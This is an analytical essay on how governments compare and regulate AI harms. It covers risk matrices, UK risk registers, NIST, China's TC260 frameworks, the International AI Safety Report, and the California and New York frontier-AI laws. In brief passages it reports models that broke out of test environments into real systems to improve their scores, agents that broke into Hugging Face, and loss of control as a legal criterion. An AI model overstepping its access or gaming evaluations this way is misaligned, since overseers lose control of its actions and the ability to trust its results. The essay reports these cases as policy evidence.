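The hardest comparisons come after the inventory of harms, when someone scores each harm for likelihood and impact. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Assessors place each harm in a cell, and the cell's colour or number sets the harm's priority. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as a concise way to present complex data and get quick results from a workshop, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Even careful users have difficulty using one grid for both a slow, near-certain harm and a disaster that has never happened.

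### A pandemic and a chatbot on one grid

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces two risks. An AI-assisted pandemic has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million people. Bad medical advice from chatbots kills about 500 people every year, scattered across the country. Officials use this grid, also invented:

| Band | Yearly likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
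| 1 | Below 0.2% | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 2 to 10 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 11 to 100 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 101 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 |

The score is the product of the two bands, so the pandemic gets 1 × 5 = 5 and the chatbots get 5 × 4 = 20. Yet the pandemic's expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, 20 times that of the chatbots.

The main cause is the top impact band, which has no upper limit. An accident that killed 1,001 people would score 5 for impact, the same as a pandemic that killed 10 million. The bottom likelihood band causes the opposite error. That pandemic would also score 5 if its yearly chance were one in a billion, though its expected toll would then be one death per century.

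The grid can mislead officials about safeguards too. Better vaccine research that cut the pandemic's yearly chance from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would save 9,000 expected lives a year but leave the score at 5. A campaign that cut chatbot deaths from 500 to 100 would save 400 lives and lower the score from 20 to 15. Officials who had to show falling scores would choose the campaign.

### Cox's results

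Talbot lists the main findings of *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 mathematical critique by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 per cent. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

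He shows that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more likely harms on a list tend to be less severe. In a small example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as "low", and the two always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a harm "medium" if one of the two measures is high and "low" if neither is.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Matrix rating |
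|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Middling | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.065 | Medium |

The middling harm gets the lowest rating, although its expected harm is more than twice that of the others. On this line, every harm the matrix rates "low" has a higher expected harm than every harm it rates "medium". The matrix therefore puts all of those pairs in the wrong order, whereas coin tosses would get about half of them right.

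Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's article, notes that such negative correlations are quite common, because many situations mix frequent small risks with rare large ones. A merged framework for AI harms does this almost by design, since it covers both biased loan decisions and engineered pathogens.

The design of the matrix affects which harms rank lower. Suppose each band on the likelihood and severity scales is ten times the one below, and three harms have bands of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3. All three have about the same expected harm. Multiplying the bands gives 5, 8 and 9, which ranks the middling harm highest, whereas adding them gives 6 each time. Multiplying scores on such a scale therefore pushes both rare disasters and very common mild harms down the list.

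Cox also proposed a minimum condition for a roughly reliable matrix, called weak consistency, which requires every risk in the highest category to be larger than every risk in the lowest. The lowest likelihood band includes probabilities close to zero, so even its most severe cell contains risks with almost no expected harm. A matrix that meets the condition therefore can't place any cell of that band in the highest category, which means an extremely unlikely catastrophe can never be a top priority, however many people it would kill.

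### When nobody knows the probability

Calculating expected harm directly would avoid these errors, but it requires a probability. Suppose that experts put the yearly chance of the invented pandemic anywhere between one in a million and 1 per cent:

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Score on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
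| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 15 |

The chatbots score 20 and rank first in every row of the grid, but by expected harm they rank first in two rows and second in three. The order changes at a yearly pandemic chance of one in 20,000. From the record alone, it would take about 60,000 years without such a pandemic to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was lower.

Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't settle the matter either. If all five are equally credible, their mean is about 0.22 per cent, or 22,000 expected deaths a year, and 90 per cent of that comes from the most pessimistic estimate. The median gives 1,000 deaths a year. Both are common ways to summarise estimates, but the pandemic looks 44 times as bad as the chatbots if an analyst uses the mean and only twice as bad if they use the median.

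Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people can't agree on the probabilities or on a model for estimating them. AI catastrophes are a clear case. In 2023, according to TechRound, the UK's Government Office for Science wrote that many experts saw a threat to humanity from frontier AI as having "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". The House of Lords Library describes both the likelihood and the impact of losing control of AI as uncertain.

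Experts in a more recent survey were much more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked them about 24 kinds of AI risk. They saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 risks if current trends continue. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the chance was still above 10 per cent for five of these: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

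The two sets of experts were answering different questions. The survey's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and either falls far short of a threat to humanity. The definition also shows that a single scale can raise the rank of slow harms as well as lower it. It treats a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally bad, which implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Unemployment can cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so the low value per death makes it easier for a structural harm to count as catastrophic.

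Slides on the NIST website, apparently about the same survey, list five severity levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The middle level equates 1 to 99 deaths with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or roughly $1 million per death, so the implied dollar value of a life seems to fall as the disasters get bigger. If the experts divided their probability among five levels, the tendency to split it evenly would also tend to raise the figure for catastrophe, since an even split gives each level 20 per cent. The survey is good evidence that many experts take both slow and sudden harms seriously, but weaker evidence of how likely either is.

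### Britain's single register

The British government has tried ranking slow and sudden risks together and, later, separately. Its National Security Risk Assessment is internal, and the National Risk Register is the public version. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of a special House of Lords inquiry, describes the 2019 assessment, which covered about 130 risks, malicious and non-malicious, chronic and acute. For each one, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst imaginable. They scored its likelihood over the next two years and its impact, both from 1 to 5, with each point representing a tenfold increase. Then they plotted the results on a matrix and made one department responsible for each risk.

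The House of Lords committee found that this process failed to account for chronic or long-term risks and was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer". A two-year window understates both kinds of risk, because a harm that builds up over 20 years may do little in the first two, and a disaster expected once in 1,000 years has only a 0.2 per cent chance of happening in that time.

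Combining malicious and non-malicious risks also caused problems. Flood records cover a long period, but there are few statistics on attacks, and the committee noted that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That is at least one full band on the government's scale. Vallance warned that calculating likelihood differently for malicious and non-malicious risks could skew planning and funding. He also cautioned ministers against judging how much attention a risk deserved solely from its position on the matrix.

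Officials averaged the impact scores for seven kinds of damage, from deaths to international relations. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that such an average wasn't meaningful. A disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would average 1.6.

The 2017 register also underestimated the toll of a disease like Covid-19. It gave pandemic flu and new infectious diseases the same likelihood, 4 out of 5, but estimated that a flu pandemic could kill 20,000 to 750,000 people and a new disease, such as a coronavirus, up to 100. By January 2023 the UK had recorded about 211,000 Covid-19 deaths, according to the peer who opened a debate on the inquiry's report (Parallel Parliament, 2023). On a five-band scale where each band is ten times the one below, the estimate for a new disease was more than three bands too low.

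The mistake lay in the scenario officials chose to score, so better arithmetic would not have corrected it. A high rank also did not guarantee preparation. The government had treated pandemic flu as a top-tier risk since 2010, and a 2016 government exercise called Cygnus showed that its plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. One participant told the inquiry that there was little will to act on the lessons because the EU referendum and Brexit were competing for attention.

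### Splitting the list in two

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government agreed with the "spirit" of the inquiry. In the next register, the Cabinet Office (2023) extended the window for non-malicious risks to five years and removed chronic risks so that emergency planners could focus on discrete events. It said the government would keep managing chronic risks through ordinary policy work.

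Two years later, in July 2025, the UK Government published a separate document on slow harms, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 long-term challenges, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, disinformation and the dominance of global technology companies. The document describes the usual scoring of probability and impact as less effective for problems that are systemic and lasting. The government gathered evidence on each risk, ran workshops on how it might develop, and mapped how it could affect other risks.

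The emergency register kept its matrix, with some improvements. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the impact score now depends mainly on the most severe kinds of damage, so averaging should no longer hide a high death toll. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen now has the highest impact score and a 5 to 25 per cent likelihood. But the scenarios still exclude "highly unlikely extremes", which account for most of the expected harm from some tail risks.

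The different time windows also make malicious and accidental risks harder to compare. Officials assess malicious risks over two years because such threats can change quickly. Suppose an attack and an industrial accident each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The accident ranks higher only because its window is longer. It has a 9.6 per cent chance over five years, which puts it in band 4, while the attack has a 4 per cent chance over two years, which puts it in band 3.

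#### Where AI ended up

The Lords inquiry took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. The government added AI to the public register in 2023 and described its risks as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor. In the same edition, the government restricted the register to acute risks and used AI as an example of a chronic one.

The AI entry in the 2025 analysis merges malicious harm such as fraud, accidental harm such as biased decisions, and structural harm such as unemployment, an arms race and the concentration of power. It also links AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

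A sudden loss of control over AI does not fit well as either a chronic or an acute risk. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include it. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July 2026 guide still used AI as an example of a chronic risk.

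By October the government was treating some AI risks as possible emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, and warned that such incidents could spread faster and more widely than the events governments usually plan for. The government also planned to look at stronger protection for hospitals and utilities against loss of control. The AI break-ins of mid-2026 probably influenced these decisions more than any risk assessment did.

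#### What the split gained and lost

Assessing slow harms separately from sudden disasters allowed a method that suits them. The 2025 analysis could describe how AI might affect employment over many years without inventing a probability for it, and unemployment no longer had to be ranked against floods on a matrix. Emergency planners got a list they could use. The government has since partly reconnected the two kinds of risk by requiring the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse.

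The main loss is that nobody can compare the two lists, because nearly all of the register's 95 risks have a place on the matrix, while the chronic risks have no scores or ranking. A minister who has money for one more programme must still choose, but can't tell from these documents whether to spend it on AI-driven unemployment or flood defences. Even so, leaving the chronic risks unranked may be more honest than giving them a false ranking.

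Slow harms may also have lost standing. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government calls the national assessment its "single, authoritative" account of the most serious acute risks. The chronic analysis carries less weight, as it notes that the remedies it lists are examples and may not represent current policy. It also describes itself as a snapshot, due to be replaced before the end of this Parliament, which could mean 2029. That schedule may suit soil erosion, but the analysis's AI entry estimates that the computing power used for training doubles every three to four months.

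Misclassifying a risk can also do damage. In an April letter, the Green MP Sian Berry (2026) objected that the government was handling possible state interference with digital services as part of its chronic risks, in a separate and confidential process. She argued that such interference would be a specific, acute event. The government has published its chronic analysis, so the process isn't wholly secret, but her point about classification is sound, and it also applies to AI agents that escape human control.

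Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of a system by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, who described it to the House of Lords inquiry. Renn profiles each risk on nine points, including uncertainty, reversibility and the delay before damage appears, rather than simply dividing risks into fast and slow. He then groups the risks by how to manage them. "Damocles" risks are severe but very unlikely, like an accident at a nuclear plant. "Cassandra" risks are likely and severe, but cause little concern because the damage comes late, as with climate change. The grouping helps officials choose a suitable response to each risk, but it doesn't determine how much money each group gets.

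### Four ways to decide

A framework needs a rule for choosing between unlike harms, even if it lists them separately. Four common rules give quite different results for the invented pandemic and the chatbots.

Adding scores on the original grid gives the pandemic 1 + 5 = 6 and the chatbots 5 + 4 = 9, so the chatbots come first. The mistake is in the grid's bands, not the addition. If officials used tenfold bands for both measures and extended the impact scale to 10 million deaths, the pandemic would get 3 + 8 = 11 and the chatbots would still get 9. With good bands, adding scores roughly follows expected harm and makes trade-offs visible. But the total depends heavily on the pandemic's probability, which nobody knows, and a low likelihood score can offset the impact score of almost any disaster.

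Officials who act on the worst case ignore probability and try to prevent the worst outcome. They put the pandemic first whether its yearly chance is 1 per cent or one in a million. This protects against tail risks that nobody can quantify, but officials could leave 500 people to die every year for as long as anyone could describe something worse. Advocates can also raise a harm's priority by describing a more elaborate and deadly version of it, which they can nearly always do. Britain's "reasonable" worst case limits this by leaving out the extremes, but deciding what to leave out again requires a judgement about probability.

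Governments can also set a separate limit for each category of harm. Suppose the government will accept no more than a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of the pandemic and no more than 100 chatbot deaths a year. Both harms exceed their limits, so officials have to act on both and can't use progress on one to excuse failure on the other. Company capability thresholds work similarly, but use a model's test results instead of a probability. Separate limits require action on every harm that exceeds its limit, but do nothing about harms that have no limit. They also don't determine what to do first when there isn't enough money to meet them all. Officials might spend heavily to reduce chatbot deaths from 101 to 100 while leaving alone a pandemic risk just below its limit. And nobody can verify that a yearly chance is below one in 100,000.

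The government could reserve at least 20 per cent of the money for each harm and let officials allocate the other 60 per cent as they judge best. Suppose £100 million would either prevent all the chatbot deaths or halve the chance of the pandemic, and smaller sums would have proportionally smaller effects.

| Share for pandemic / chatbots | Expected lives saved a year if the pandemic's chance is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 1,000,000 |
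|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 5,000 | 5 |
| 80% / 20% | 4,100 | 104 |
| 20% / 80% | 1,400 | 401 |
| 0% / 100% | 500 | 500 |

The reserve prevents the worst results in either column. Officials who trust the low estimate give up 99 lives a year by keeping 20 per cent for the pandemic, and gain 900 if they are wrong. Officials who trust the high estimate give up more, 900 expected lives, to be sure of saving at least about 100. A steady budget also keeps a team of specialists together through years without a disaster. But a minimum guarantees only that money is spent, and a protected team may waste it. If every new heading brings its own minimum, the number of headings will again start to determine the budget.

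| Rule | Which harm gets priority | What it protects | What it can neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding scores | Chatbots on the original grid, the pandemic on a better one | Frequent harms with good records | Disasters with a low or unknown probability |
| Worst case | The pandemic | Tail risks nobody can quantify | Steady harms that never become disasters |
| Separate limits | Both, until each is within its limit | Any harm that has a limit | Harms without a limit, and the order of work |
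| Reserved budget | Both, in part | Long-term work on each harm | Whether the money does any good |

A mix of rules seems better than any single rule for harms this different. Officials could compare risks by expected harm where decent statistics exist, as with chatbots and self-driving cars, and use limits or reserved budgets so that the priority of the pandemic risk doesn't depend on those comparisons.

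### Objections to putting tail risks first

The budget table illustrates a danger in prioritising tail risks. An official who compared only its two estimates, and thought the higher one had just a 15 per cent chance of being right, would save the most expected lives by giving the pandemic the whole budget, because the potential gain is so large. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. Someone claims, without evidence, that a device has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year, eight times that of the pandemic, and nobody can prove the number wrong. But someone else could claim, with equally little evidence, that banning the device carries the same risk.

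One reply is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in 10,000 a year. But then a large risk can be ignored if people split it into enough separate entries. If ten pathogens each have a one-in-20,000 chance a year of causing a pandemic, each falls below the cut-off, even though their combined chance is about one in 2,000.

It makes more sense to judge a probability by the evidence for it than by its size. The chance of dying on a single car journey is tiny, but the estimate is based on millions of journeys, and people sensibly wear seat belts. The claim about the device has no evidence behind it. AI-assisted pandemics fall in between, because natural pandemics have happened and researchers can test parts of the path, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. If the experts in the 2026 survey are even roughly right, some AI catastrophes are far too probable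 for the mugging objection to apply. Their estimates are still judgements, though, so a government shouldn't commit most of its budget based on that survey alone.

Another objection is that people who work on tail risks rarely find out whether they are succeeding. A campaign about chatbots can count deaths each year and change course, but a pandemic team could spend 30 years on useless measures and see the same result as a team that had prevented a disaster. The pandemic team can partly solve this problem by measuring intermediate steps, such as how many days a laboratory needs to identify a new pathogen.

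Some people also object on moral grounds that near-certain victims have a stronger claim to help than a larger number of statistical ones. The chatbots are almost certain to kill 500 people next year, while the pandemic will probably kill nobody. Others reply that the people a pandemic would kill are just as real, and that nobody would accept the same argument from an engineer who skipped the safety checks on a dam.

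Governments can also plan without settling on a probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates possible futures that the office first developed in 2023 to help policymakers deal with uncertainty. Officials can test policies against several such futures and prefer those that work tolerably well in all of them, such as a laboratory network that would help against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. This reduces the influence of any single guess about likelihood, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios, and those can be too mild, as when British officials expected at most 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

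## Which harms governments study, advise on and regulate

Governments also write AI frameworks for others to follow, ranging from long lists of advice to short laws with fines. Harms that feature prominently in the advice can be missing from the laws. For instance, China's official guidance and the International AI Safety Report both cover AI's effect on jobs, but California and New York left it out of their laws on the most capable models.

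### Long lists of advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four parts. An organisation decides who is responsible for risk ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), tests it ("measure"), and acts on the results ("manage"). NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

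In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists twelve risks and about 200 suggested actions. Some of the risks are mainly malicious, such as help with making weapons, and others are mainly accidental, such as harmful bias and confident false statements, which NIST calls "confabulation". Environmental damage is the closest to a structural harm, and neither unemployment nor market power has its own heading. Weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical and NIST abbreviates them as "CBRN".

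NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some evidence behind them and left out speculative dangers from future systems, so the profile has no heading for loss of control over AI. OpenAI's entry criteria had almost the opposite effect. They can include a disaster that has never happened, but false statements and bias, which easily meet NIST's standard, would be unlikely to reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths.

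#### China's annual framework

China's closest equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new law.

Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks. As Sheehan and Singer explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), it went much further than the first version on both slow harms and disasters. TC260 had previously mentioned work only briefly and ambiguously, but now warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. It also warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and proposed "circuit breakers" for loss of control in extreme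 situations. At least on paper, TC260 therefore didn't have to choose between diffuse harms and tail risks when it lengthened its list.

Sheehan and Singer asked how the Communist Party would prioritise among so many risks. They pointed out that control over politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules up to then, and that privacy, discrimination and effects on work had been secondary. A reader of the framework alone could easily miss this.

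In September 2026 TC260 replaced version 2.0 with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has three groups of risks:

- Inherent risks come from the technology, and include false output, bias, poisoned training data and models that exceed their permissions.
- Application risks come from using it, and include AI agents that misuse their access, robots that injure people and automated cyberattacks.
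- Derivative risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, together with the possibility that AI escapes human control.

These groups cut across the split between malicious, accidental and structural harm. Data poisoning by a hacker and bias accidentally introduced by a programmer both count as inherent risks. The derivative group includes both slow social change and loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report classes as a malfunction. This group is also the shortest, with about two of the eleven pages on risks and one of the six on technical countermeasures. That may be sensible in a technical committee's document, since engineers can do more about a software flaw than about unemployment.

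Version 3.0 puts much more emphasis on AI agents. It has a separate appendix on managing them, and describes models that broke out of test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also accuses certain countries of using export controls to maliciously cut off supplies of chips and software, and lists this as a risk. Few other countries would word it that way, and the list reflects China's dispute with the United States as well as what AI systems can do.

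TC260 grades particular uses of AI by their setting, level of intelligence and scale, instead of ranking the three groups against each other. It then matches safeguards to the grade. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, describes this matching as one of the main changes in emphasis from earlier versions. Counting scale should give diffuse harms more weight, because a mediocre medical chatbot with 100 million users could get a higher grade than the same chatbot with a thousand, even if no single mistake hurts more than one person.

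#### From advice to rules

Chinese officials can turn this kind of advice into rules quickly. Four months after the framework's first version, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compared the framework to NIST's, but expected China to turn advice into binding requirements much faster.

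Even the advisory text has some force. In an interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that the framework isn't compulsory but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. A Chinese company that ignored it would take a larger risk than an American company that ignored NIST.

China's measures of July 2026 also set more specific rules on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes them as part of a move from broad principles to detailed requirements, and mentions emotional chatbots among the technologies that have created new risks. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a diffuse harm, so Chinese regulators are evidently willing to regulate harms that aren't sudden.

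### How the international report shrank

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give policymakers a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The report doesn't recommend policies, but its choice of what to cover can still influence priorities.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered six "systemic risks" in the broad sense: jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers two, jobs and human autonomy. It also no longer has a section on bias, which the first edition had classed as a malfunction.

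The page counts show how much the balance changed:

| Part of the chapter on risks | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 26 pages (27%) | 26 pages (50%) |
| Malfunctions | 22 pages (23%) | 13 pages (25%) |
| Systemic risks, in the broad sense | 39 pages (41%) | 12 pages (23%) |
| Other | 9 pages (9%) | 1 page (2%) |

Malicious use takes up the same number of pages as before, but its share of the chapter has almost doubled because the other parts shrank. Page counts are a crude measure of attention, and part of the change comes from moving the discussion of openly downloadable models to another chapter. But the fall from 39 pages to 12 is too large for that move alone to explain.

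The category also gained a section on human autonomy, which covers what happens to people's skills and judgement as they come to rely on AI. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, highlights a study in which doctors became 6 per cent worse at finding tumours during colonoscopies after several months of working with AI assistance. The section also discusses companion chatbots, which have tens of millions of users. Some studies link them to loneliness, while others find no effect or the opposite. The report gives these diffuse harms more space than it gives jobs.

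Bengio said the team had narrowed the report, after extensive consultation, to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Evidence on these risks is especially uncertain, which makes a careful review more valuable, and a new United Nations scientific panel could examine broader concerns. The narrower scope leaves out harms that weaker models also cause, much as the EU experts left discrimination off their compulsory list.

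The team applied this test loosely. People can become dependent on a companion chatbot even if it doesn't use a frontier model, and translators were losing work to AI well before 2026. Market concentration has a fairly strong link to the frontier, since few companies can afford to train the most capable models, yet it no longer has its own section. Whether these harms get proper attention now depends on the UN panel. If its members cover them well, policymakers lose little, but a minister who reads only the safety report will find no dedicated discussion of bias or privacy.

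### Ranking by urgency and consequence

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, another international document, covers a wide range of harms and ranks them openly. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group of experts behind it for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It divides the risks into five areas: crime and misuse, the reliability of information, failures in critical systems, slow effects on society and thinking, and catastrophes.

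They judge each situation by its urgency and by its potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Four combinations lead to four kinds of response:

| Situation | Example | Priority |
|---|---|---|
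| Urgent, but each incident is fairly local | Voice-cloning fraud | React quickly and contain it |
| Less urgent, with wide effects that build up | Fewer jobs for young people | Monitor for years and adjust early |
| Urgent, with wide and irreversible effects | A model that can help design pathogens | Test and add safeguards before release |
| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Minor errors in an office tool | Routine checks |

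The examples illustrate the four situations, but the group set no numerical thresholds. As in Ortwin Renn's system, slow harms get a response that suits them, but the priority for these harms is also the least demanding. A company that finds a dangerous capability may have to postpone a release, but nobody has to do anything in particular when monitoring shows that young people are losing jobs.

Qiao and colleagues consider crime, information and critical systems the most pressing areas now, partly because they produce records. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathered about 2,700 media reports of AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. The group cautions that more reports do not necessarily mean more incidents.

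Evidence for slow harms such as job losses looks weaker than evidence for voice-cloning fraud, where a victim can point to a specific call. Between June 2022 and June 2026, South Korea lost 285,000 jobs among people aged 15 to 29, and 268,000 of those were in industries with high exposure to AI. The Bank of Korea could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

The group also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did fairly well on laws and institutions but worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments that rank harms by recorded incidents therefore rely on records that most don't yet collect systematically.

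### The single-incident rule

California and New York have turned a much narrower set of concerns into law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature's findings list "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk but don't mention structural harm.

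The law's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, sets several conditions for a catastrophic risk. A developer must be able to foresee that its model will materially contribute to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

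- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people could easily find elsewhere, or from lawful activity by the federal government.

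Under the single-incident rule, whether deaths happen in one incident can matter more than how many there are. The law covers the risk of a model helping to plan a nerve-gas attack that kills 51 people, but it may not cover the risk of 5,000 people dying one at a time over several years.

An earlier draft would have drawn the line elsewhere. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it required more than 100 victims, but they could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. Some invented cases show the difference:

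| Foreseeable risk | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| A nerve-gas attack planned with a model's expert help kills 51 people | Not covered | Covered |
| With a model's expert help, one group makes a chemical weapon and uses it in 40 attacks, killing five people each time | Probably covered, as one scheme | Doubtful, unless a court treats the attacks as one incident |
| An agent that has escaped its developer's control tampers with medical devices and kills 5,000 people in separate events | Probably covered, as a course of conduct | Doubtful, for the same reason |
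| Bad medical advice from a chatbot kills 5,000 people, one at a time | Doubtful, as bad advice is hardly a dangerous capability | Not covered |

Legislators therefore broadened the definition for medium-sized disasters and narrowed it for harm that builds up. The law doesn't define "single incident". A prosecutor could argue that the agent's escape was the incident and the 5,000 deaths its result, just as one release of a pathogen can kill people for months. The medical chatbot falls outside the definition both because its deaths are separate and because bad advice isn't among the three kinds of conduct, so removing the words "single incident" would not make the law cover it.

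The list of conduct also excludes much malicious harm. If a criminal closely directs a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage, the clause on cyberattacks doesn't apply, because the attack had meaningful human oversight. The legislature mentioned AI-enabled hacking in its findings, but the definition mostly covers hacking by AI systems without such oversight.

#### Why lawmakers might want a single incident

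A cumulative count would cover nearly every popular model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and its advice contributes to one death a year for every 5 million of them. The total would be 100 deaths a year, twice the California threshold, even if the chatbot prevented many more by sending people to a doctor. If every large company's main product counted as a catastrophic risk, the category would no longer help focus attention on pathogens.

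A single incident is also easier to investigate than harm spread across thousands of cases. After an explosion, everyone agrees that something happened, and investigators can ask what role a model played. Deciding whether a chatbot contributed to one patient's death from untreated cancer requires medical judgement, and somebody would have to judge thousands of such cases.

These are good arguments against simply adding up deaths, but they don't justify ignoring the total. Lawmakers could set a limit on the rate of harm, such as one serious injury per million users, or compare users with similar people who don't use the product. Drug regulators do something like this when they look for side effects that no single case could prove. The law would then define disasters and accumulated harm separately, with different duties for each.

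Other laws also fill part of the gap. Most state AI laws and proposals focus on subjects such as bias and discrimination, and New York's is unusual in targeting catastrophe, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Families can also sue over individual deaths. If these other laws work, a narrow catastrophe law does little harm to other priorities, though none of them would give the state a count of all 5,000 deaths.

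#### What the law makes companies do

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. It makes promises like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies enforceable, but mostly lets the companies decide what to promise.

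Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The threshold here is much lower in one respect, because a loss of control that injures one person is enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 apparently injured nobody, so such a break-in would be reportable mainly if the model had used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Qiao and colleagues describe that model as circumventing controls, which may or may not amount to deception.

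From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of these incidents. Deaths from ordinary bad advice won't appear in it, so legislators who use the summary to decide what to regulate next will see more evidence about the harms they already chose to regulate. The law also requires officials to review each year whether its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are up to date, but it doesn't require them to review its definition of catastrophic risk.

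#### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with nearly the same definition as California's. When the governor first signed it in December 2025, it covered "critical harm" involving at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, signed in March 2026, adopted California's threshold of more than 50 people and its requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

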